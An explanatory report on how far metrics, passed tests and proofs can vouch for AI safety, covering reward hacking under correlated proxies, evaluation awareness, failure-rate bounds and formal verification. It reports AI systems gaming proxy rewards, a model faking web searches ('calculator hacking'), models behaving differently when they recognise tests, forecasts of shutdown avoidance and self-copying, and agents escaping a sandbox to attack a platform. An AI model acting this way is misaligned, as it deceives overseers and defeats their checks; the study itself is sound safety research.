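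Even when a surrogate predicts the true outcome well, a small improvement in the surrogate may not reliably predict any benefit. Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse suggested finding the smallest effect on the surrogate that would. If predictions from the first four rows had a margin of error of 6 points either way, a fall of 0.05 in the score would be too small, since it predicts a benefit of only 4.2 points. A fall of 0.10, which predicts a benefit of 8.4 points, would be enough.

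### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. He had in mind the British authorities' attempts to manage the money supply. People now apply this principle, known as Goodhart's law, to many other targets, such as exam results and hospital waiting times.

Improving a metric can fail to improve the property it is meant to track, even when anyone can check the metric by counting. Take an efficiency score defined as correct answers per thousand tokens. Suppose a model answers 60 easy questions correctly using 500 tokens each, then spends 5,000 tokens on each of 40 hard questions and gets 20 right. It has 80 correct answers from 230,000 tokens, an efficiency of about 0.35. If training teaches it to skip the hard questions, it has 60 correct answers from 30,000 tokens, and its efficiency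 rises to 2. The score is still accurate, but the model is less useful because it no longer solves any hard questions.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of the law in 2018.

| Variant | Why the relation fails | Example with the pathology score |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high metric also selects for lucky errors. | The best-scoring of 20 models owes part of its result to chance. |
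| Extremal | The relation is different at extreme values. | A model with a score below any in the sample reasons in an unfamiliar way. |
| Causal | The intervention changes the metric by a route that does not involve the property. | A penalty on long-winded text lowers the score but leaves the reasoning idle. |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the metric. | A supplier trains its model on the test questions. |

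The regressional variant is the mildest. If scores and ratings are jointly normal with a correlation of r, a model that is k standard deviations better than average on the score will, on average, be rk standard deviations better on the ratings. The best of 20 models typically scores 1.87 standard deviations better than average. With a correlation of 0.8, its expected advantage on the ratings is 1.5 standard deviations. That is smaller than its advantage on the score, but choosing by the score is still better than choosing at random. In the other three variants, a better score can come with a worse result.

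In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how optimising a language model for a metric affects the property the metric stands for. They treated the scores of one large reward model, a network that scores answers, as the truth, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell. When they did this by picking whichever of several answers the smaller model scored highest, the gain in the larger model's score followed d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 0.9 when d is 3 and falls to zero when d is 6.

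### Correlated proxies

This rise and fall suggests that a correlation may support a limited amount of optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns that idea into a theorem about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The true reward represents what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward used in training.

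One definition of reward hacking starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reward training. The reference distribution is how often that policy meets each situation and takes each action there. A proxy is r-correlated if its Pearson correlation with the true reward over this distribution is r, where r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy.

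The definition excludes a reward that is the opposite of the true one, which would produce bad behaviour but was never a reasonable proxy. It also excludes a policy that improves only slightly, since a disappointing result is not hacking. Under an earlier definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, a proxy had to be impossible to hack, and in general only the true reward itself, up to rescaling, qualified.

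The hypothetical developer's 0.8 can't be used directly as r in the formulas below, because it is a correlation across the averages of 20 models, while the theory's r is a correlation across the situations and actions of one policy.

The other quantity the theory needs is the distance between the new policy's behaviour and the reference distribution, which it measures by the χ² divergence:

χ² = Σ (new share − reference share)² / reference share

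The sum covers every combination of situation and action. If there are only two combinations, and training raises the share of one from 10% to 50%, χ² is 0.16/0.1 + 0.16/0.9, or about 1.8. If the share rises from 1% to 50%, χ² is about 24. χ² therefore grows quickly when a policy makes rare behaviour common.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived the tightest bound that these quantities allow. Let G be the new policy's gain on the proxy, in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy. The gain in true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward, satisfies

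true gain ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

To see why, rescale the proxy P and the true reward T so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference distribution. The true reward then splits into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder:

T = rP + √(1 − r²) · U

U also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is uncorrelated with P in the reference distribution. If P averages G and U averages u under the new policy, the true gain is rG + √(1 − r²) · u. The proxy gives no information about u, so we still need to limit how negative u can be.

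For each combination of situation and action, let w be the new share divided by the reference share, minus 1. Over the reference distribution, the average of w² is χ², the average of wP is G, and the average of wU is u. Since P and U are uncorrelated and have the same spread, they behave like perpendicular axes, and G and u are the components of w along them. By Pythagoras's theorem, G² + u² cannot exceed χ², so u is at least −√(χ² − G²). Substituting this value into the expression for the true gain gives the bound.

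Suppose r is 0.9 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. At χ² = 2, the lower bound on the change in true reward is 0.9 − 0.436 × 1, or +0.46, so the true reward must improve. At χ² = 10, the behaviour has moved further and the bound falls to 0.9 − 0.436 × 3, or −0.41, so the same correlation and the same gain on the proxy no longer guarantee an improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues' original bound was (1/r)[G − √((1 − r²)χ²)], which gives +0.43 and −0.42 in these two cases. It is never higher than the newer bound, but both are positive exactly when G is positive and χ² is below G²/(1 − r²). The newer bound can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, but not for any additional policies. For a gain of one standard deviation, the limit on χ² is 2.8 when r is 0.8, 5.3 when r is 0.9 and 50 when r is 0.99.

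### What the bound leaves open

A negative lower bound shows only that harm is possible. At χ² = 10 the true gain could be anywhere from −0.41 to +2.21, because u can be positive or negative. If the change in behaviour is unrelated to U, the true gain is rG, or 0.9. The worst case occurs only if training moves the policy towards the behaviour where the proxy most overstates the true reward. Optimising the proxy may well do this, but the correlation alone doesn't show whether it will.

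There is no bound for behaviour that never occurs in the reference distribution. Its reference share is zero, so χ² is infinite if the new policy ever produces it. The true reward for such behaviour could be arbitrarily bad without changing r, because r is an average over behaviour that does occur.

The bound also assumes that r is known. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest estimating it from a sample of cases with known true rewards and using the lower end of Fisher's confidence interval. If the estimate is 0.9 from 50 independent cases, the lower end is 0.83, and the guaranteed gain at χ² = 2 falls from 0.46 to 0.27. Successive actions by one system are rarely independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

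Improvement is even harder to guarantee for long texts. Suppose training changes the probabilities of each token slightly and independently, so that χ² is 0.01 per token. Over 1,000 tokens, χ² compounds to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 21,000. For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, r would then have to exceed 0.99997 to guarantee any improvement. A developer could get a smaller distance by comparing only how often each broad type of answer occurs, but this is valid only if both rewards depend solely on the type.

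### Experiments with proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the theory in five settings. In a traffic simulator, the true reward was a short average commute, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. The two were correlated under normal driving. The optimised policy stopped a car on the motorway slip road and left it there. As a result, traffic on the motorway never had to slow down for merging cars, and the cars behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

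In a pandemic simulator, the policy set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political consequences. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The language-model experiment used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. In a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, the proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

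All five proxies were correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising them without restraint led to reward hacking every time. Laidlaw and colleagues then subtracted a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward and compared this with the usual penalty in language-model training, which is based on the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies' choices of action. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

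| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual KL penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The glucose result shows why the choice of penalty matters. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes nearly the same choices as the reference policy, so a penalty on choices stays small. But the reductions add up, and the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. The χ² penalty compares the situations the two policies reach as well as their choices. For an ordinary chatbot, which gets one prompt and writes one answer, the two comparisons are equivalent, but they can differ for agents that act over many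 steps.

These results suggest that a suitable penalty exists, but they are weaker evidence that a developer could find it. The table reports results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who could measure the true reward would have little need for the proxy. In the traffic simulator, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a true reward of −54.35, nearly as bad as no penalty. The "true" reward in the language-model experiment was itself another metric, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they had found that it could be hacked too.

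Liu, Sun and Zheng instead trained policies for the worst case, searching for the policy with the best guaranteed result across every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their method achieved a higher true reward than the reference policy in all five settings, but Laidlaw and colleagues' method did better in three: traffic, tomatoes and the language model.

The pandemic simulator is the clearest example of a metric improving while the property got worse. When Liu, Sun and Zheng ran the older method, the proxy reward rose from −12.01 to −10.61 while the true reward fell from −12.01 to −12.84, which is reward hacking despite the penalty. The reference policy had the same average on both rewards, so the omitted political cost apparently played almost no part in its behaviour. A correlation measured on that behaviour therefore could not show how much the omission would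 matter. The new method raised both rewards to −11.01.

Part of the older method's trouble was that its penalty relied on a poor estimate of the distance. The method trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and calculates χ² from that network's output, but Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the network's error barely changed from its starting value in the traffic simulator. With much more training, the policy spent about half as much time in behaviour unknown to the reference policy, but its true reward in traffic fell from −666 to −799.

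The new method's performance depends heavily on the assumed value of r. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best estimated worst case, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. In traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy's true reward of −1,004. The other seven values gave results between −1,034 and −1,428.

The estimated worst-case gain of the chosen policies was negative in all five settings, from −0.10 for the language model to −268 for traffic, so none of them came with a guarantee of improvement. The true reward improved anyway in these simulators. But a policy that copied the reference would have had a worst-case gain of zero, so training had not solved the worst-case problem it was meant to solve.

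Knowing more about the true reward can make the bound more useful. In one variant, Liu, Sun and Zheng assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of features already in the proxy, which rules out many of the worst cases. The estimated worst-case gain in the pandemic simulator was then +0.65. It fell to −0.17 when they allowed for political cost, which the proxy lacked, so the guarantee depends on which features are included.

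### Heavy-tailed errors

Two proxies can have the same correlation with the true reward and still respond differently to optimisation, because a correlation describes typical cases and gives little information about extreme ones. A proxy's error is the difference between it and the true reward. The error is heavy-tailed if very large values, though rare, are much more common than in a normal distribution. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in 2024 that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy while gaining essentially no true reward, which they called "catastrophic Goodhart".

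Suppose the probability that an error exceeds t is 1/t³, for t above 1. An error above a million then occurs once in 10¹⁸ answers. A policy that produces such an answer once in 1,000 raises its average proxy reward by at least about 1,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.03. It behaves normally in the other 999 cases, so a penalty on KL divergence barely increases. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 1,000 would require a KL divergence of at least 500,000.

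The χ² divergence does reflect it, and is about 10¹² in the same example, because it depends on the ratio of the probabilities, not the ratio's logarithm. The correlated-proxy bound is then so negative that it gives no assurance. This is the main reason to prefer χ² when a proxy might contain rare, enormous errors.

Similar results hold for selection when the metric is the sum of the true value and an independent error. If both are normally distributed, selecting cases with higher and higher metric values keeps raising their average true value. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, the average true value of the selected cases eventually falls back to the average for all cases, because almost every extreme metric value comes from an extreme error.

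These theorems do not show that current reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined some open reward models and found results consistent with light tails. A pathology score between 0 and 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors, because no error can be larger than 1. Such a score can still fail in the other ways, since none of them requires a very large error.

### Feedback between metric and property

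*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that researchers should judge a surrogate by whether proposed improvements in the metric continue to match improvements in the property as optimisation proceeds, rather than by correlation. Its model is the Watt governor, which controls a steam engine. When the load on the engine falls, the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. When the load rises, the valve opens. This feedback keeps the steam supply matched to demand.

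Correlations can be misleading in such a system. A perfect governor would hold the engine's speed constant, so speed would not correlate with load, even though load affects speed and the governor corrects for that effect. In training, a correlation can also stay high after the metric has stopped matching the property, as in these invented checkpoints, where higher is better on both measures.

| Checkpoint | Metric | Property |
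|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 58 |
| 4 | 80 | 61 |
| 5 | 90 | 57 |

The correlation across the five checkpoints is 0.85. But as the metric rises in steps of 10 points, the property gains 10, 8 and 3 points, then loses 4. A developer who looked at the individual steps would stop at the fourth checkpoint, but the correlation alone gives no reason to stop there.

The talk's abstract gives an argument but no data, and the correlated-proxy theory is still needed. In that theory, the value of a correlation already depends on how far the behaviour has moved, and the theory can sometimes give assurance in advance. Checking the match requires measuring the property during training. For the pathology score, the developer could run a slower, more thorough test at intervals and keep its results out of the reward. If the developer then tried many training recipes and kept the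 one that did best on the slower test, that test would also become a surrogate.

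## What a record of passed tests can guarantee

The hypothetical developer also wants to cite its pathology score in the safety case for release, which needs a bound on how often the model will fail. A record of passed tests can provide this bound as a statistical guarantee, but the correlation of 0.8 doesn't. Unlike a formal proof, a statistical guarantee has a small chance of being wrong even when its assumptions hold.

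*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that formal verification is hard to apply to large systems, and that statistical verification suits uncertain systems better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers of robots and self-driving cars should aim to prove a bound on the failure rate, because proving safety in every situation takes too much computation. The acceptable rate depends on the stakes. The paper cites limits of 1 failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and 1 per billion flight hours for aircraft.

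### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same probability p of failing each test, and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for complications they have never seen, as long as n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

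The 95% is how often the method works. If a company tested 20 models that each failed at a rate of 3/n, about one of them would pass every test. One observed failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

By this rule, 300 clean answers would support the claim that the model's reasoning is idle in at most 1% of answers. But the developer needs a way to check whether the reasoning behind each answer was idle. If the check catches only half of the idle cases, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and the developer needs 600 clean answers to support the same claim.

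Even a low bound on the failure rate is inadequate when a system is used very often. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At a billion uses a day, that is 300,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 billion clean tests.

### The cost of showing very low failure rates

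Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. At that failure rate, one copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take an average of about 114 years.

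Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together in only about 3 runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure is then about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million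 inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if failures were independent.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 task in 1,000 and its monitor misses, on average, 1 case of misbehaviour in 1,000. The rate of undetected misbehaviour is 1 in a million only if the monitor's average holds for this model's misbehaviour. A monitor from the same model family may miss exactly the cases the model gets wrong.

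### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three does not use anything the developer knew before testing. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes existing beliefs, and updates it with the test results. In one simple version, the prior has the same effect as b earlier clean tests, and the 95% bound after n new clean tests is 3/(b + n).

Suppose the developer counts its previous model's record as a million clean tests of the new model. After 10,000 clean tests of the new model itself, the upper bound on its failure rate falls only from 3 per million to 2.97 per million, so nearly all the confidence comes from the belief that the old record applies.

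*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that, for an observer with no useful prior knowledge, conventional software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To expect a billion failure-free hours with the same 50% confidence, the observer would need to have already seen a billion.

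Littlewood and Strigini also considered a development method whose n earlier products all met their reliability requirements. If the observer began with no opinion, the probability that the next product will succeed too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product falls short. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they point out that there is no accepted measure of similarity. The assumption is especially doubtful for a new language model with different training and abilities from earlier ones.

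*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against being deliberately conservative and recommends using all the available information. It also warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 10,000 tests without a failure, for example, two common priors of this kind give expected failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. This factor of two is a good reason to state the prior, but it is small compared with the gap between the failure rates testers can demonstrate and those aircraft safety requires.

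New evidence can also weaken a prior. Anthropic's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment failures rose from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants therefore need separate safety mechanisms.

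### When the assumptions fail

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent, the system stays the same, and the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use. AI developers often can't meet any of these conditions.

Tests are not independent if they are variants of one another. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes a test suite made up of many similar variants of three scenarios. A model that behaves well in one variant will probably behave well in the next. For groups of m related tests, a rough correction is

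effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If 10,000 tests come in groups of 100 and ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 917 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.33%.

Developers also change their systems after testing them. A repair may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. A developer who retrains a model after a failure therefore can't count the old model's passed tests towards the new model's record. Failure rates can also change while the model stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For the median type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during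 one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the variation.

Test questions written to be difficult are a poor sample of what users ask. Williams and colleagues instead took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. When the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types of misbehaviour where they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

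The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. A larger sample would not have corrected these errors, and the 3/n bound does not account for them.

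Sampling also misses rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest testing dangerous kinds of conversation more heavily, then adjusting the results for how often those conversations occur. For example, if 1 conversation in 1,000 concerns weapons, 3,000 weapons tests without a failure put the rate of weapons-related failures below 1 in a million conversations overall. The tests give no information about failures on other subjects.

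The bound does not apply to an adversary who chooses inputs because they cause failures. If a model fails on 0.03% of ordinary questions, an attacker who finds one of those questions can ask it every time, so the failure rate for the attacker's requests may approach 100%. A clean record can't rule out such questions. He and colleagues distinguish conditions that don't react to the system, such as the weather, from those that do, such as people trying to break its safety measures. For the latter, they recommend evaluating the reasonable worst case instead of an average. A developer could hire independent attackers and apply the rule of three to their attempts, but the result would hold only for attackers with similar skill, time and knowledge.

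### Models that recognise tests

Even if test questions cover the same topics as users' questions, a model may tell them apart and behave differently, so a test can overstate or understate how much the model misbehaves. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, used simulated environments. It notes that a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in reality, while one that recognises a test of its alignment may misbehave less. Most of the models it tested considered in most samples whether internet services were simulated, but every model except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

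Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. The first row of this table covers all their traditional tests, and the other two cover only the alignment tests.

| Measure | Real conversations | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate run of the model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning says that someone is evaluating it | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.80% |
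| The model's reasoning discusses how people oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 61.87% to 76.03% |

The first row shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. The simulated conversations were much closer to real ones, with rates within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures.

Anthropic's system cards report similar problems. The card for Mythos 5 (2026) describes rates of test recognition as "significant, and not always verbalized". The card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it is being tested. For Haiku 4.5, the company withheld its full results on the three scenarios because it did not trust them to reflect how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

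In some tests, models rarely remark that they are being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models showed signs of recognising the test in under 5% of cases in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such remarks extremely rare, but considers it likely that models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it.

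Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what models say with their internal activity. In six open models, a probe could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty questions gave no sign that the model recognized a test. Across individual questions, the rank correlation between the probe's score and what the model said never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. Counting models' remarks about being tested may therefore miss much of their recognition. However, the probe may partly detect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat.

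A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for the bound only if it changes the model's behaviour, and experiments disagree on whether it does. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. When told that a prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test their behaviour, the models mentioned testing more often and almost all became less biased. The note may also have prompted them to be careful, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of recognition.

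*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several other experiments on models that recognise tests. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then changed its internal activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This shows that recognising a test can control behaviour in a model trained to have this flaw, but other models may not have the flaw. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say someone is testing them. Heidari and colleagues also altered activations, which made models talk more about being tested, but the researchers measured only what the models said, not whether the models behaved more safely.

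Suppose a model recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well in them. Only the remaining tests provide information about its behaviour in use, so the bound becomes

3 / [(1 − q)n]

If the model recognises 99% of tests (q = 99%), 10,000 clean tests bound the failure rate at 3%, which allows up to 30 million failures a day at a billion uses a day. If the model recognises every test, the results give no bound. If recognition makes no difference to its behaviour, the original 0.03% bound still holds. A developer could vary how often the model recognises tests and see whether the failure rate changes, but this experiment also needs a very large sample when failures are rare.

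### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, sets a cut-off that new cases will exceed no more often than a chosen rate. It does not require a correct model of the data. To use it on a language model's answers, a developer would take these steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers.
2. Give each correct answer a score for how unusual it looks to the model.
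3. Sort the scores and, for an error rate α, take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 questions and an error rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th lowest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the cut-off, so the set of answers will include the correct one at least 95% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the scoring method is poor, but the set may then be too large to be useful.

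Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted this idea to longer answers in 2024. Their method splits an answer into separate claims and removes the least certain ones until the rest should all be correct with the chosen probability. On factual and mathematical questions, it could guarantee an 80% to 90% chance of correctness while keeping most of the original text.

The method requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that their order makes no difference to their joint probability. This is slightly weaker than independence, but it still fails if users' questions change or an adversary interferes. The guarantee is also an average. A 95% success rate could consist of 99% on the nine tenths of questions that are harmless and 59% on the tenth that are dangerous. The method also needs a large sample to guarantee a low error rate. If α is below 1/(n + 1), the required position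 is beyond the end of the list and the method has to keep every possible answer. An error rate of 1 in a million therefore requires about a million questions with known answers.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt produces a harmful output. This gives more information than a single test result, because a prompt that looks safe after one attempt may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They then estimate how the highest of these probabilities will grow as users send more prompts.

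Let Q(n) be the probability that only 1 prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are positive constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test sample. The equation comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples.

For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a harm probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, 1 prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 0.2%, and 1 in 100,000 at least 1.7%. A developer who tried 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no failure, but could still forecast failures at a larger scale.

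Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts did so 72% of the time. Most of these forecasts were of the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation to calculate than the probability of any useful instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

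They also forecast how often models answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no test prompt had produced a probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

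These forecasts have no confidence level, so they are not statistical guarantees. They depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the worst in the sample, and they assume that later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues never forecast across more than a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They expect the trend to continue at larger scales, but Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation applies, because checking the trend at a billion uses would require the tests the method is meant to replace.

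## What a formal proof about an AI system establishes

Passing more tests lowers the upper bound on a system's failure rate but never brings it to zero. A formal proof can rule out failures altogether by showing that a mathematical model of the system meets its specification for every input in a stated set. For a neural network, the mathematical model is usually its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the formula that turns an input into an output. The specification defines exactly what the output must or must not be.

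Most safety claims are too vague to prove as they stand. The developer of the pathology score would like to prove that a model's reasoning plays a part in its answers. One exact version is that, for every question of up to 1,000 tokens, deleting the reasoning at least halves the probability of the model's answer. The developer would still have to argue that this version matches what it means by "plays a part". A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such questions, so nobody can check them one at a time.

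### Finding a failure and ruling one out

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, use logic to explain why tests are better at revealing failures than at excluding them. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, given input x, has broken its specification within s steps. Anyone can check this by running the program for s steps. The two claims of interest are then

P is unsafe: there are some x and s for which Viol(P, x, s) is true

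P is safe: for all x and s, Viol(P, x, s) is false

A single input that causes a failure proves a program unsafe. A passed test covers only one case, so passed tests prove a program safe only if they are known to cover every case. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so an engineer could in principle test them all. In practice this is infeasible even for 300 bits, which allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

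Kang and Kim apply this to two events in 2026. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested the isolation, but the agents combined several vulnerabilities that no test had covered. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. Both times, an AI system proposed candidates and a mechanical check accepted or rejected each one. A mathematician needs only one candidate to succeed, but people who rely on an isolated environment need every possible attack to fail, and an unsuccessful search doesn't establish that. Kang and Kim prove that a cleverer search can't remove this difficulty, because if no procedure can identify all unsafe programs, any automatic search that eventually stops will miss infinitely many of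 them.

Even without a proof, a clean test record can bound a system's failure rate, and a low rate is enough for many uses. Calling such a system a "lucky guesser" at best therefore goes too far. On the view behind that phrase, a claim is assured only if someone has derived it, and there are no degrees of assurance.

### Covering every case at once

A proof can cover infinitely many cases without going through them. Software engineers usually do this by finding an invariant, a property of the program's state that meets three conditions:

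1. It holds when the program starts.
2. No step of the program can destroy it.
3. As long as it holds, the program has not broken its specification.

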